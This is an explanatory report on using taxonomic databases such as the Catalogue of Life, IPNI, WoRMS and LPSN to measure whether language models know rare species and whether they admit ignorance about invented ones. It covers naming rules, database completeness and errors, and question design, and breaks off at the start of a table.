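# Using taxonomic databases to measure what language models know about rare species and whether they admit ignorance

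## What is a taxonomic database, and why test a language model with one?

A taxonomic database is an organised record of the scientific names that biologists have given to organisms, living and extinct. The largest hold several million names. Some belong to familiar animals, and others to beetles or mosses mentioned in only a handful of documents. Biologists built these databases to keep track of species and to make sure two people writing about a plant mean the same plant.

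Researchers also use taxonomic databases as a source of test questions for language models. A language model is an AI system that learns from a large body of text to predict what text comes next; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model can write about an obscure moss as fluently as about dogs, whether or not it has learned anything about the moss. Researchers therefore ask about real species, both famous and obscure, and about species that do not exist, and count how often the model answers correctly, makes something up or admits that it does not know.

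### How a species gets its name

The scientific name (or binomial) of the platypus is *Ornithorhynchus anatinus*. The first word names the genus, a group of closely related species, though the platypus is the only species in its genus. The second word is the species epithet. Taxonomists often add the name of the person who first described the species and the year of publication, which gives *Ornithorhynchus anatinus* (Shaw, 1799).

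The addition is not part of the name. The International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature (ICZN) publishes the rules for naming animals, and under its *Article 51. Citation of names of authors* a writer may leave the author out. The parentheses mean that the author first placed the species in a different genus.

This happened with the platypus. The English naturalist George Shaw described it in 1799 as *Platypus anatinus*, but *Platypus* had been the name of a beetle genus since 1793, according to the Mammal Diversity Database's *Ornithorhynchus anatinus* page. Shaw's genus name was therefore a homonym, a name spelled the same as one already given to a different organism. ICZN's *Article 52. Principle of Homonymy* normally allows only the older of two homonyms to be used, so *Platypus* remained the beetles' name. The mammal became *Ornithorhynchus anatinus*, which combines Shaw's epithet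 with the next available genus name, published by Johann Friedrich Blumenbach in 1800.

Blumenbach had also given the animal a full name of his own, *Ornithorhynchus paradoxus*, which is a synonym, or another name for the same species. Naturalists kept naming the platypus for more than a century. The Australian Faunal Directory's *Species Ornithorhynchus anatinus (Shaw, 1799)* lists seven species names besides Shaw's, and two more for regional subspecies. The accepted name (zoologists tend to say "valid name") is the one a database currently uses for the species, in this case *Ornithorhynchus anatinus*.

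Some synonyms are based on the same original specimen, so they must refer to the same species. Others are based on different specimens, and experts have to decide whether these belong to the same species. They may decide differently in ten years. Synonyms can have a large effect on a dataset. *The taxonomic name resolution service* (Boyle, Hopkins and colleagues, 2013) describes a compilation of plant records from the Americas that contained 22,100 distinct species names. After researchers corrected the misspellings and replaced the synonyms, 12,980 accepted species remained. Anyone who marks a language model's answers against a list of names has the same problem, because a model that replies with a synonym may have identified the right organism.

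### Records of names, lists of species and merged lists

The historical record shows whether somebody published a name, but deciding whether the name stands for a distinct species takes judgement. Databases differ in which of these they cover.

A nomenclatural database records only the history of names. The International Plant Names Index (IPNI), for example, covers vascular plants, roughly the ferns, conifers and flowering plants. For each name, it gives the spelling, the author, the specimens that fix the name's meaning, and the place and date of first publication. It does not show whether botanists still use the name. IPNI's *FAQs* refer readers elsewhere for accepted names, synonyms and present-day distribution.

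Plants of the World Online, a website of the Royal Botanic Gardens, Kew, displays the World Checklist of Vascular Plants, a taxonomic checklist whose editors judge which names to accept, which to treat as synonyms and where each species belongs. They leave some names "unplaced", for example because no original specimen survives to show which plant the name's author had in mind. The editors generally follow the latest published classification, but they sometimes delay a change until the evidence is stronger. Two careful checklists can therefore disagree about a species without either containing a mistake in the ordinary sense.

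An aggregator merges many checklists into one. The best known is the Catalogue of Life, which aims to cover all organisms and comes in two releases. According to Catalogue of Life's *Download* page, the base release of June 2026 draws on 165 global sources that experts have scrutinised, and holds 2,250,638 species and 5,397,623 names. The extended release of May 2026 adds regional lists, digitised literature and DNA-based identifiers, and holds 2,484,225 species and 7,851,869 names. Banki and Plata (2025), in *A more comprehensive Catalogue of Life now Live!*, describe its contents as being of "different gradients of quality". The website now shows the extended release by default. A report that a name "was not in the Catalogue of Life" is incomplete unless it says which release was searched, because the two differ by about two and a half million names.

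A plant name usually enters IPNI first. The Kew checklist then takes it from IPNI and adds an assessment, and the Catalogue of Life takes the checklist, according to the Catalogue of Life's page *The World Checklist of Vascular Plants (WCVP)*. A name's appearance in all three is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three. A new name can take up to two years just to reach IPNI, and in the meantime a real species may look like an invented one.

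### Asking about a real species and an invented one

Most of the tests are closed-book, so the model must answer from its training alone. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, for example, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) tested up to 57 models on the traits of bacteria without retrieved documents, database access or worked examples. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* points out that most deployed assistants add web search and other tools to the underlying model, and an assistant with web search could look a species up. A closed-book score describes what a model absorbed in training and is weak evidence of how well the same model would do with a search engine.

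Suppose someone asks a closed-book model in which country *Ornithorhynchus anatinus* lives in the wild. "Australia" is correct, and "New Zealand" is a factual error. "I don't know" is an abstention, meaning the model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. This abstention is also a false refusal, because the answer is well known.

Now suppose that the same person writes, "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." The animal does not exist. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) made up such names for *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They mixed words from real names in the Integrated Taxonomic Information System, a database that covers plants, animals, fungi and microbes, and then checked that the new combinations did not occur in it. The right response is to abstain, or to say that no such animal seems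 to exist. If the model described a small insect from Portugal (*lusitanica* means roughly "Portuguese"), it would have treated an invented name as real, which is a false acceptance. The description would be a fabrication, meaning a specific claim presented as fact without basis.

Real fabrications look much like this. Asked about *Koponeniella brandegeei*, another product of the mixing, a Claude model from 2024 described "a flowering plant native to Mexico" and added that this was about all it could confidently provide. The model probably based its guess on the name, since botanists have named many Mexican plants *brandegeei* after the collector Townshend Brandegee. Scientific names often contain hints about places, people and appearance, so a model can write a believable description of a species from its name alone.

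The false acceptance rate is the share of invented names that a model treats as real. Bang and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2024, and found rates from 11% to 95% on mixed names. The false refusal rate is the share of answerable questions on which a model abstains. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a false acceptance rate of zero but would be useless.

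The wording of the question also affects whether a model admits ignorance. A prompt such as "I want to know more about..." implies that the subject exists. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested 21 models on more than 60,000 non-existent terms from many fields and found that even frontier models fail to abstain, especially when the prompt presumes that the thing exists. When Münch and colleagues tested invented bacteria, their prompt told the model to answer "NA" if the name was not a real species. This presumably made their test easier to pass, and a false acceptance rate from one design does not apply to the other.

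### Factual errors and hallucinations

Bang and colleagues argue for a narrower use of "hallucination" than the common one, which covers anything a model gets wrong. They define a factual error as a statement that conflicts with an established source about the world, and a hallucination as a statement that conflicts with or is not supported by the model's training data and prompt. In a closed-book test, the prompt contains little besides the question, so whether an answer is a hallucination depends on the training data.

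An answer that matches a model's training data is often correct, but it can also be wrong, and a correct answer can lack any basis in that data. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ended in September 2023. Asked at the end of 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it named Tokyo. This matched its training data but was wrong, because the Paris games had taken place by then. A similar error can easily occur with species. A model whose information about the platypus came from books of the early 1800s might call it *Ornithorhynchus paradoxus*, which would be scored as wrong against a modern checklist despite matching those books. A model with no information about some snail might answer that it lives in Madagascar, happen to be right, and get full marks.

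The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Training a model to abstain when unsure reduces hallucination but teaches it no new facts. Giving it up-to-date documents corrects factual errors but does not by itself teach it to recognise when it doesn't know something.

A taxonomic database can directly reveal only factual errors in a model's answers. Its entries record what taxonomists have published and concluded, not which texts a company collected to train the model, and Münch and colleagues note that most models' training data is not publicly accessible. When a model gets a rarely mentioned species wrong, the database therefore cannot show whether the model garbled information from its training data, repeated an outdated source or invented the answer.

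Bang and colleagues get around this in two ways. They base questions with real answers on Wikipedia, assuming that nearly every advanced model has trained on it, and they use invented names for questions without answers. If nobody has ever published a name, no training text can describe the species, so any detail the model supplies must be a hallucination. This reasoning is sound as long as the name really is unpublished. But searching a database can only show that the name is missing from that database, and Hobern, Barik and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a global list of accepted species VI*, state that no complete global list of described species exists.

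Because the training data is hidden, the term "false refusal" is also hard to apply. Any large model's training data covers the platypus, so declining a question about it is clearly a false refusal. But if only four web pages mention a bacterium, the database may hold a correct answer that was never in the training data. If "answerable" means that an answer exists, abstaining there counts as a false refusal, even though an honest model should abstain. The more obscure the species in a test, the more of its false refusals will be of this kind.

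### What makes species names attractive as test material

The first reason to test a language model with a taxonomic database is the number of questions it can supply. Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 questions from Wikipedia for their test of short factual answers, a respectable number for this kind of work. The base release of the Catalogue of Life has more than two million species, each with a place in the classification that a program can check. Invented names are even easier to produce. Bang and colleagues made 2,000 for each of their categories, and they can make new ones for every round of testing so that developers cannot train a model on the list.

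Scientific names are also close to unique, so it is much easier to search a body of text for mentions of a species than for mentions of most people or places. A question about "John Smith" could concern thousands of people. The zoological naming rules exist largely to stop two animals from sharing a name, though duplicates still occur. ICZN's *Article 53. Definitions of homonymy* gives the example of *Cancer strigosus*, which Linnaeus used for one species in 1761 and Herbst used for another in 1799. The rules also allow an animal to have the same name as a plant. Such cases are uncommon, and the author and year are usually enough to identify the organism.

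Taxonomic databases also include both famous and obscure species. When Münch and colleagues searched Google for the exact names of bacteria, *Escherichia coli* returned 118 million results and *Qipengyuania xiamenensis* returned four. Both are real species with the same kind of name and database entry, so an experimenter can ask the same question about each and see how a model's answers change when less has been written about the species. Few other subjects offer so wide a range among items that are otherwise so similar. Search results are only a frequency proxy, a measurable stand-in for how often a name occurred in a model's training data.

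Finally, the databases seem to provide a test of existence. A name is either on record or it is not, so researchers can study real and invented species side by side. Jung and Gonen argue that a model's behaviour on non-existent things can serve as a proxy for its behaviour on rare ones, where models are also prone to hallucinate. A model may barely distinguish a species that appeared in four documents from one that appeared in none.

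These advantages rest on assumptions about the databases and the models. The entries must be accurate and complete enough to serve as an answer key. Researchers must be able to estimate how often a name occurred in text that outsiders cannot inspect. A correct answer must also reflect knowledge of the species, rather than a guess from the Latin or memorisation of the database. For instance, a model could work out the platypus's family, Ornithorhynchidae, from its genus, Ornithorhynchus, without knowing that the animal lays eggs. The central question is whether, despite these difficulties, researchers can use taxonomic databases to measure soundly and on a large scale what language models know about rarely mentioned species, and whether the models admit it when they do not know.

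## How complete and accurate are the databases?

No taxonomic database is both complete and accurate for all organisms, and the lists with the most names have generally had the least checking.

### Sizes and upkeep

The Catalogue of Life listed 207,636 species in 2000 and 2,221,237 in 2025, according to the table of past editions on its *Download* page. It still grows by roughly 50,000 species a year. Some of these are new discoveries, and others were already known but missing from the contributing lists. The total can also fall, as it did by about 52,000 between the 2012 and 2013 editions, so the species count depends on the edition as well as the release.

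It is hard to tell how many known species are still missing. The Catalogue's description of its September 2026 edition, in Global Names' *Catalogue of Life*, puts its coverage at "just over 80%" of known species and estimates that taxonomists recognise 2.3 million living species. The base release has about 2.25 million species, some of them extinct, which would be about 98% of that estimate. The 80% figure apparently hasn't been recalculated, since it also appears in the description of the May 2023 edition by Bánki (2023) and the Catalogue has gained well over 100,000 species since then. The 98% is unreliable too, because the 2.3 million is an estimate and some of the species now listed will turn out to be synonyms of others.

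The extended release has about 45% more names than the base release but only 10% more species. Most of the extra entries are presumably synonyms, names of subspecies and other ranks, and DNA-based identifiers. Programs add these entries from tens of thousands of sources, and the Catalogue's editors warn in Global Names' *Catalogue of Life XR* that this may introduce errors, partly because the sources disagree. Banki and Plata explain that the website marks each added name with an "XR" icon. Researchers can therefore leave the added names out.

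Many studies have used a different merged list, the GBIF backbone. The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF) is an international network that collects records of where organisms occur, and the backbone was the list of names it used to organize them. Its sources varied widely in quality. According to GBIF's *New source datasets* (2017), the Catalogue of Life supplied about 3.3 million names to that year's version, but 309,820 came from records of type specimens (the specimens that fix the meaning of a name) and 285,859 from The Plant List, a checklist last updated in 2013.

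GBIF last updated the backbone in 2023 and has now replaced it with the Catalogue of Life's extended release. *Big Week In Biodiversity Informatics* (Du Clos, 2026) reported that the new website went live in mid-June 2026. On 2 July, *Migration Guide* (Waller, 2026) announced that rgbif, a widely used package for querying GBIF, would also use the extended release by default. Older versions of the package still query the backbone unless the user tells them otherwise, so two researchers who checked GBIF in 2026 may have used different lists.

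The Integrated Taxonomic Information System (ITIS) is much smaller. It started in 1996 with 208,458 names from a US oceanographic code list and had more than 993,000 by June 2026, according to ITIS's *Data Development History*. Its staff have verified over 91% of them in the literature. About 87,000 names from the original list remain unverified and are labeled as such.

In *An authoritative classification and catalogue of marine names*, the World Register of Marine Species (WoRMS) reports 251,474 accepted species, 98% of them checked, and 525,800 names including synonyms. WoRMS explains that "checked" means a taxonomic editor has checked the name, but not necessarily every detail of the entry. About 350 taxonomists around the world contribute to the register, according to VLIZ's *Ten remarkable new marine species from 2025*.

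Several lists cover only plants. IPNI, the record of published plant names, had 1,895,201 entries in March 2026, according to Global Names' *The International Plant Names Index*. World Flora Online, a checklist run by a consortium of botanical institutions, had 1,648,360 in its June 2025 edition, according to Global Names' *World Flora Online Plant List 2025-06* (2025). iFlora, a Chinese plant-name service, gives counts for Plants of the World Online and for the plants in the old GBIF backbone.

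NCBI Taxonomy, from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, organises the names attached to genetic sequences. It is tempting to use because it is easy to download. Boyle and colleagues included it in their name-matching tool but cautioned users in 2013 against standardising names with it, because it lacked many species, classified others inconsistently and contained many informal labels for unidentified organisms.

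| Database | Scope | Names | Who checks them | Updates | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of Life, base release | All organisms | 5,432,444 (September 2026 edition) | Specialists who maintain the contributing lists | Monthly | Global Names |
| Catalogue of Life, extended release | All organisms | 7,851,869 (May 2026) | Specialists for the base; programs merge the rest | Monthly | Catalogue of Life |
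| GBIF backbone | All organisms | 2,241,809 for plants alone (August 2023) | Programs merged the source lists | None since 2023 | iFlora |
| ITIS | All groups, with large gaps | About 993,000 (June 2026) | ITIS staff and partners | Monthly | ITIS |
| WoRMS | Marine species | 525,800 (November 2026) | About 350 taxonomists | Continuous | WoRMS |
| IPNI | Vascular plants | 1,895,201 (March 2026) | Editors at three botanical institutions | Continuous | Global Names |
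| Plants of the World Online | Vascular plants | 1,440,076 (July 2025) | Compilers at Kew and outside reviewers | Weekly | iFlora |
| World Flora Online | Vascular plants, mosses and liverworts | 1,648,360 (June 2025) | Specialist networks, with Kew's checklist for other groups | Every six months | Global Names |
| NCBI Taxonomy | Organisms with genetic sequences | 210,214 for land plants alone (2013) | NCBI staff | Continuous | Boyle and colleagues |

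Most of these counts include the names of genera, subspecies and varieties as well as binomials. *The World Checklist of Vascular Plants, a continuously updated resource* (Govaerts, Nic Lughadha and colleagues, 2021) reports that Kew's checklist, the list behind Plants of the World Online, had 1,383,297 names in April 2021, of which 996,093 were names of species. Duplicates can also inflate a total. IPNI combined three older, overlapping indexes, which may partly explain why it has about 450,000 more entries than Plants of the World Online.

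### Does a new name have to be registered?

If every new name had to be registered centrally, a name's absence from the register would show that the name did not exist. Registration rules differ between animals, plants, fungi and bacteria.

We can infer very little from a name's absence from ZooBank, the official online register that the ICZN has run since 2008. Zoologists can publish a new animal name in a printed journal without registering it anywhere. Since 2012, the ICZN's rules have required authors to register an electronic publication in ZooBank before it appears and to include evidence of this in the publication, but the requirement covers only the article or book as a whole. Authors usually register the names in it too, but a name can be valid without its own entry. Most animal names are also older than ZooBank and are included only if somebody chooses to add them.

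Plant names do not need registration either under the 2018 edition of the botanical code, although institutions may offer it. Botanists compensate by searching the literature. Every week, Govaerts, who compiles the Kew checklist, goes through the new journals and books that reach the Kew library. Govaerts and colleagues report that the compilers learn of many online journals only if an author writes to them. A plant name missing from both IPNI and the Kew checklist is probably either very recent or not a published species name.

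The rules for fungi are much stricter. Since 1 January 2013, a new fungal name has been valid only if its author obtains an identifier from a recognised repository (Index Fungorum, MycoBank or Fungal Names) and prints it with the description. If a name supposedly published in 2020 is in none of these repositories, it has no standing under the rules. Older names did not need an identifier, so curators have to find them in the literature.

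Bacteriologists went further. In 1980 they published lists of approved names, and any older name not on the lists lost its standing. Since then, a new name has had to appear in one journal, now called the *International Journal of Systematic and Evolutionary Microbiology*, either in an original article or in a list validating names first published elsewhere. The List of Prokaryotic names with Standing in Nomenclature (LPSN) compiles these names and is the closest thing to a complete register for any large group of organisms.

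Even LPSN cannot show that nobody has ever used a name. Microbiologists publish some names in other journals and never have them validated. Since 2022 a separate code has allowed them to name bacteria from genome sequences, and botanists have traditionally named the cyanobacteria under their own rules. An invalid name can still appear in hundreds of articles, any of which may be in a language model's training data. For a test of invented names, whether a name has appeared in print matters more than whether it is valid.

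For bacteria and recently named fungi, a name's absence from the databases is therefore good evidence that the name doesn't exist. It is fair evidence for plants and poor evidence for animals, which make up most known species. The evidence is also weaker when the database is smaller. ITIS, which Bang and colleagues used to check their invented names, has less than a fifth as many names as the Catalogue of Life's base release.

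To make sure an invented name is new, researchers should search the largest lists available, including the poorly checked ones. If the name happens to match a misspelling in the extended release, they can easily invent another. A wrong entry does much more harm when researchers use it to mark answers about a real species, so the base release or a specialist checklist is better for that purpose.

### How many names are missing?

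Kew's compilers worked through the plant genera from A to Z between 1988 and 2019 and added about 190,000 names that IPNI or its predecessor lacked, compared with a total of 1.4 million. Most of the missing names were for subspecies and varieties, which the older index did not record systematically before 1971. Govaerts and colleagues warn that many of these are still missing. The gap is probably much smaller for ordinary two-part species names. On its page for Kew's World Checklist of Vascular Plants, the Catalogue of Life gives the checklist a completeness score of 95.

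Kindt (2020), in *WorldFlora*, matched the plant names in four existing datasets against a copy of World Flora Online, allowing for small differences in spelling. Depending on the dataset, between 94.7% and 99.9% of the names had a credible match. This suggests that World Flora Online covers most of the plant names researchers already use. The figures may overstate its coverage of rarely mentioned species, because names that appear in a dataset have already attracted some attention.

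Coverage of animals is more uneven. In *A Globally Integrated Structure of Taxonomy supporting biodiversity science and conservation*, Sandall, Maureaud and colleagues examined nine groups: ants, butterflies, crabs, dragonflies, mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and the daisy family. For each group, they used a list of accepted names and synonyms assembled with specialists for Map of Life, which maps where species live. They compared these lists with six widely used databases, as they stood at the end of 2021, and counted the names in each database that had no match, even as a synonym or variant spelling.

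Among butterflies, 15% of the names in the Catalogue of Life and 15% of those in NCBI Taxonomy had no match in the specialist list, even though that list included more than 113,000 synonyms and other alternative names for about 19,000 accepted species. The Open Tree of Life, which combines published evolutionary trees, had the worst results. In six of the nine groups, between 12% and 47% of its names had no match.

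These percentages are not error rates, because an unmatched name may be either a misspelling in the database or a genuine synonym that the specialists missed. To find out, somebody would have to look up a random sample of the names in the original publications. The comparison does show that a researcher who checks butterfly names against only one good list will often fail to find one that another good list contains.

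GBIF (2022) examined why some names supplied by data publishers did not match a species in its old backbone. Some referred to hybrids, some to subspecies or varieties, and some were too badly formatted for a program to read. Others had several possible matches, and the program could not choose between them. The remaining names might have been misspelled or missing from the backbone. An automatic look-up may return the same failure for all of these, so "no match" should not be recorded as "no such species" without further checks.

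Agosti, Döring and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Collaborative Workflow to Expand Taxonomic Coverage in the Catalogue of Life* that the Catalogue and its contributors struggle to keep up with new species. They describe how Plazi, an organisation that extracts data from taxonomic publications, supplies material for the extended release.

### Clerical errors

Two careful people with the same documents would agree about clerical errors, such as a misspelled epithet, a wrong year or a name entered twice, but they might disagree about whether two beetles belong to one species. An answer key should contain as few clerical errors as possible. Where taxonomists disagree, the key can only list one side's answer or accept several.

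Boyle and colleagues distinguish five problems with names. Software can often correct misspellings and replace synonyms based on the same specimen. It needs more information, such as the family, to distinguish homonyms like *Oenanthe*, which is both a bird genus and a plant genus. An expert has to resolve synonyms based on different specimens. The hardest cases are names that some experts use for a broader set of organisms than others do, because the name alone does not show which set is meant.

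Some spelling differences are not errors. The Latin ending of an epithet often depends on the grammatical gender of the genus, so *nitidus* may become *nitida* when a species moves to another genus. Boyle and colleagues' tool treats these endings as equivalent, while a program that compares names letter by letter would count them as different.

The accepted spelling of a name can also change when the naming rules change. *Curating an online checklist for Erica L. (Ericaceae)* lists variant spellings of names in *Erica*, the large genus of heathers. It marks the names whose accepted spelling would revert to the original if botanists adopted proposals put to their July 2024 congress in Madrid. A correct checklist could therefore be out of date a year later, even if nobody had learned anything new about the plants.

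The databases do not always give authors and years consistently. Sandall and colleagues graded their nine groups from 0 to 3 on whether both were consistently available, and only reptiles received a 3. They note that the grades are partly subjective. The grades also cover only whether the information is present, not whether it is correct. WoRMS stores each author citation as a single piece of text, and warns that its statistics on authors may contain duplicates and inconsistencies as a result.

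A database field left unfilled can turn into a false statement, as happened in WoRMS, which labels each species with the environments it lives in. For many freshwater and land species, the editors had left the marine label at its default, "unknown", and WoRMS counted all of these species as marine. A technical correction removed about 13,500 species from the marine total, according to LifeWatch Belgium. Before the correction, a question-writer using the WoRMS list of marine species could have marked a model wrong for saying that a freshwater snail lived in fresh water.

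Kew's compilers automatically check, for example, that every name has an author, that every synonym points to an accepted name and that every accepted species belongs to an accepted genus. The checks that Govaerts and colleagues describe catch broken links and empty fields but would miss a plausible mistake, such as 1878 typed instead of 1887.

Human review catches more, but it is uneven. *Poa annua*, a grass found almost everywhere, had 67 references in the Kew checklist, so the compilers had checked its entry at least 67 times. At the same date, experts had not finished reviewing families that together contain 203,571 accepted species, well over half of the total. The downloadable file has a column showing whether each name has been reviewed, which a researcher could use to filter names for an answer key.

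### Disagreement among taxonomists

Four global checklists cover the vascular plants: the Kew checklist, World Flora Online, the Leipzig Catalogue of Vascular Plants and WorldPlants. *The big four of plant taxonomy* (2023) matched their names against one another and found that the four gave identical information for only about 60% of the names. The differences varied strongly between plant families and increased from low to high latitudes. The increase with latitude is surprising because botanists have studied the floras of Europe and North America the longest. One possible reason is that long study has left these plants with more names to disagree about.

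Plant checklists with nearly equal totals can still differ on thousands of individual names. In the 2021 comparison by Govaerts and colleagues, the Kew checklist had 342,953 accepted species, the Leipzig catalogue 351,180 and WorldPlants 352,048, a spread of less than 3%.

Govaerts and colleagues, who run one of the four lists, nevertheless describe a "striking consensus at species level" among botanists and say that most current disputes are about genera. They are reporting their experience, whereas the 60% figure comes from a direct comparison. The two claims are compatible. If one list moves fifty species to another genus, fifty accepted names change, but botanists still recognise the same fifty plants. Lists also differ because one is newer, leaves a name unresolved or contains an error. The 40% of names with differing information is therefore not the share of species that botanists dispute.

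Flora Germanica's *Total Numbers of Accepted Species* estimates that there are 360,000 to 365,000 recognised species of higher plants, give or take about 10,000 depending on whether botanists split variable plants into several species or keep them together. This suggests that real disagreement about species may change the count by a little under 3% either way, though the margin is one compiler's estimate.

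The four checklists accept between 839 and 893 species of *Erica*, a difference of about 6%, according to the *Erica* checklist paper. The number of synonyms ranges from 1,196 in the Leipzig catalogue to 2,787 in World Flora Online. The versions date from different years, but a gap this large must mainly reflect how thoroughly each team collected old names. A program that checks a model's answers against the Leipzig catalogue would recognise fewer than half as many *Erica* synonyms as one that uses World Flora Online.

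Lists with a weaker editorial process leave more names unresolved. The Plant List, an early attempt to combine plant checklists using computer algorithms, had 1,166,054 names of vascular plants, and *LCVP, The Leipzig catalogue of vascular plants* counts 244,017 (21%) as unresolved. In the 2021 comparison, the share was about 5% for the Leipzig catalogue and under 4% for the Kew checklist. World Flora Online, which has replaced The Plant List, describes it as a work in progress meant to stimulate further research. Copies are still easy to find, but it would make a poor answer key for testing language models.

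Specialists also disagree about higher groups. In 2026, ITIS updated its entries for part of the wasp family Crabronidae, which some entomologists have divided into several families using molecular evidence. ITIS's *News* quotes a specialist who rejected the division, objecting that it ignored the wasps' anatomy, recognised too many families, threatened the stability of names and would probably be changed by the next genetic analysis. Other specialists accept the division and call one of the resulting families Pemphredonidae. A model that gives this family for one of its wasps would be wrong according to ITIS, even though these specialists would accept the answer.

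### Old names in the Württemberg records

Historical texts are a harder test for a database because they contain names that went out of use long ago. Between 1824 and 1886, the statistical office of Württemberg, a kingdom in southern Germany, published 64 volumes describing the kingdom's districts, with chapters on their animals. *Utilizing large language models to construct a dataset of Württemberg's 19th-century fauna* (Teich, Escobari and Rehbein, 2026) used language models to find the animals in these chapters and then tried to link each one to an entry in GBIF.

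Teich and colleagues drew 300 mentions at random to measure how well the linking worked. Each came with the surrounding passage and the scientific name, the German name or both. An expert reviewed the first results and recorded the correct species for each mention. In 27 cases (9%), the expert could not determine the correct species with certainty, and the researchers left these cases out of their accuracy scores.

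One of the 27 was the "Schaumwurm (*Cercopis spumaria*)" from an 1858 volume. Teich and colleagues identify the scientific name as a synonym of *Philaenus spumarius*, the common meadow spittlebug, but they could not find the synonym in GBIF or any other source. A program that checked *Cercopis spumaria* against GBIF would have found nothing, and a researcher might have concluded that the name was invented, even though the species is not obscure and the name had appeared in a government publication.

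When the team looked up the historical names directly in GBIF, they found a match for 61% of the mentions. Of those matches, 92% agreed with the expert, and the other 8% were for the wrong animal. One reason may be that a name can change meaning when taxonomists split a species. When the team used a language model to suggest modern names for the unmatched mentions, every mention received an answer, but overall accuracy fell to 83% with the best model.

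The look-up was much more accurate for birds and mammals than for insects. It agreed with the expert on 94.5% of its bird matches, 92% of its mammal matches and 62.5% of its insect matches, though the insect figure is rough because the sample contained only 23 insects. The mistakes were usually small. The look-up placed the animal in the right genus 96.3% of the time and in the right order (a broad group such as the beetles or the owls) 99.4% of the time.

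These results come from a difficult case, in which many mentions had only an old German name or an abbreviated Latin one, so they don't imply that 9% of modern database entries are doubtful. But answers about species known mainly from old books can be hard to mark, because an expert may not be able to settle every question and a language model trained on the books may use names that the answer key lacks.

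Teich and colleagues also found that GBIF gave no class for 11.5% of the animals in their finished dataset. Judging by the test sample, nearly all of these were fish. They published their results three months before GBIF changed its backbone, so this applies to the old version. Anyone who used that version to test whether a model knows a trout's class would have had no answer to grade against.

### Which fields and groups to rely on

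The order, class and phylum are the safest fields to mark, because experts who disagree about a species seldom disagree about these, and a mistaken match is usually still in the right order. The family is nearly as safe, with exceptions such as the wasps. The accepted name is usable if the marker also accepts its synonyms, preferably from more than one checklist. Authors and years are suitable where specialists have checked them, if the marker allows for different ways of writing the same author's name.

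Data on where species live need more care. In *Enhancing georeferenced biodiversity inventories*, Kopperud, Lidgard and Liow (2022) studied the cheilostomes, the largest group of bryozoans, which are small marine animals that live in colonies. GBIF and a similar database of ocean life had recorded locations for 4,549 cheilostome species, and a program found locations in published literature for 1,408. Of all these species, 79% were in only one of the two sets.

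The 79% overstates the gap in the databases, since most of those species were in the databases and were missed only by the literature search. The numbers imply that about 370 species had a location in the literature but none in the databases, which is still a quarter of the species found in the literature. The real gap may be smaller, because in testing about a quarter of the links the program accepted between a species and a place were wrong.

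A database record from Chile is therefore reasonable evidence that a bryozoan lives there, but the lack of a record from Peru does not show that it is absent from Peru. Kew's plant data are better suited to questions about where a species does and does not live, because the compilers record each species' distribution by country or region from published floras. In 2021 they described that work as nearly complete.

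Vascular plants, mammals, birds, reptiles and the checked marine species are the most promising groups for an answer key, and LPSN is a sound basis for questions about the names of bacteria. Sandall and colleagues also considered the lists of accepted names for ants, crabs, dragonflies and amphibians in good order, though dragonfly synonyms were scattered across many sources. Butterflies did worst on both accepted names and synonyms, even though they are among the most popular insects. Many other insects have few or no specialists to find the mistakes.

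The groups with the best database records tend to be those that people have written most about, which is a problem for research on rarely mentioned species. If database errors become more common as species become more obscure, a model's scores will fall for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. Before using a large set of obscure insects, a researcher should have a specialist check a random sample of the entries against the original publications, counting clerical errors separately from points on which taxonomists disagree.

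## What questions can be made from a taxonomic record?

A program can turn almost any field of a taxonomic record into a test question by inserting the species name into a fixed sentence. Some of these questions require knowledge of the species, but a model can answer others just by reading the name.

### What each field tests

Asking for a species' genus is usually useless, because the scientific name already contains the answer. *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?* (Sun, Xin and colleagues, 2024) tested models on ten classification systems, including NCBI Taxonomy, by asking whether an item belonged to the group one level above it. For a species, that group is the genus, so a typical question would be whether the bacterium *Qipengyuania xiamenensis* is a type of *Qipengyuania*, which a model can answer by comparing the letters in the two names.

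Asking for a species' genus tests whether a model has learned the current classification when the prompt uses an outdated name. In 2020, *Genomic-based taxonomic classification of the family Erythrobacteraceae* moved *Altererythrobacter oceanensis* to *Qipengyuania*, so a test could give the old name and ask for the accepted one. The epithet stays the same, so the model has to supply only the new genus. A model trained mostly on older articles may do badly even if it can answer other questions about the organism well.

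A question about a species' family tests knowledge of its genus, since all species in a genus belong to the same family. According to *Carotenoid-Producing Qipengyuania algicola sp. nov. and Qipengyuania rhodophyticola sp. nov*, *Qipengyuania* had 35 species with validly published names in July 2025, which would yield 35 family questions with the same answer. The copy of NCBI Taxonomy that Sun and colleagues used had 2,069,560 species but only 107,615 genera, so it offers about 108,000 separate facts about families. Taking one species from each genus avoids counting the same fact many times.

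Questions about the author and year test memory for bibliographic details. A model may be able to describe an organism's biology but not name the author, or may have picked up the author from a bare list. "When did scientists name this species?" is a poor question because the year depends on which event it refers to. *Herbaspirillum rubrisubalbicans*, a bacterium linked to mottled stripe disease, has four dates in LPSN: the first description in 1930, a change of name in 1949, the approved lists of 1980 and the move to its present genus in 1996.

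For bacteria, the place of origin is where researchers collected the type strain, the living culture that serves as the reference for the species name. The distribution is everywhere the species lives, which may be unknown, so a question about a bacterium should ask only where the type strain came from. Distribution is a better subject for questions about plants and larger animals, and Münch and colleagues cite a study based on the IUCN Red List of threatened species. But the answer is often a long list of countries, and a model can earn partial credit by guessing big countries with many species.

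### Six questions about one bacterium

Münch and colleagues found only four Google results for the bacterium *Qipengyuania xiamenensis*. *Comparative Genomics Reveals Genetic Diversity and Metabolic Potentials of the Genus Qipengyuania* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2022) described it along with 14 other new species from the Chinese coast.

LPSN's record for a sister species from the same article, *Qipengyuania xiapuensis Liu et al. 2022*, is typical. It gives the name and its authors, the genus, the etymology, the type strain, a gene sequence, the publications and the status of the name. The original description of *Q. xiamenensis* gives the same details, which are enough for four of the six questions below. The third and fifth need facts from the description that LPSN's fields do not cover.

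| Question | Answer | Can a model get it from the name? |
|---|---|---|
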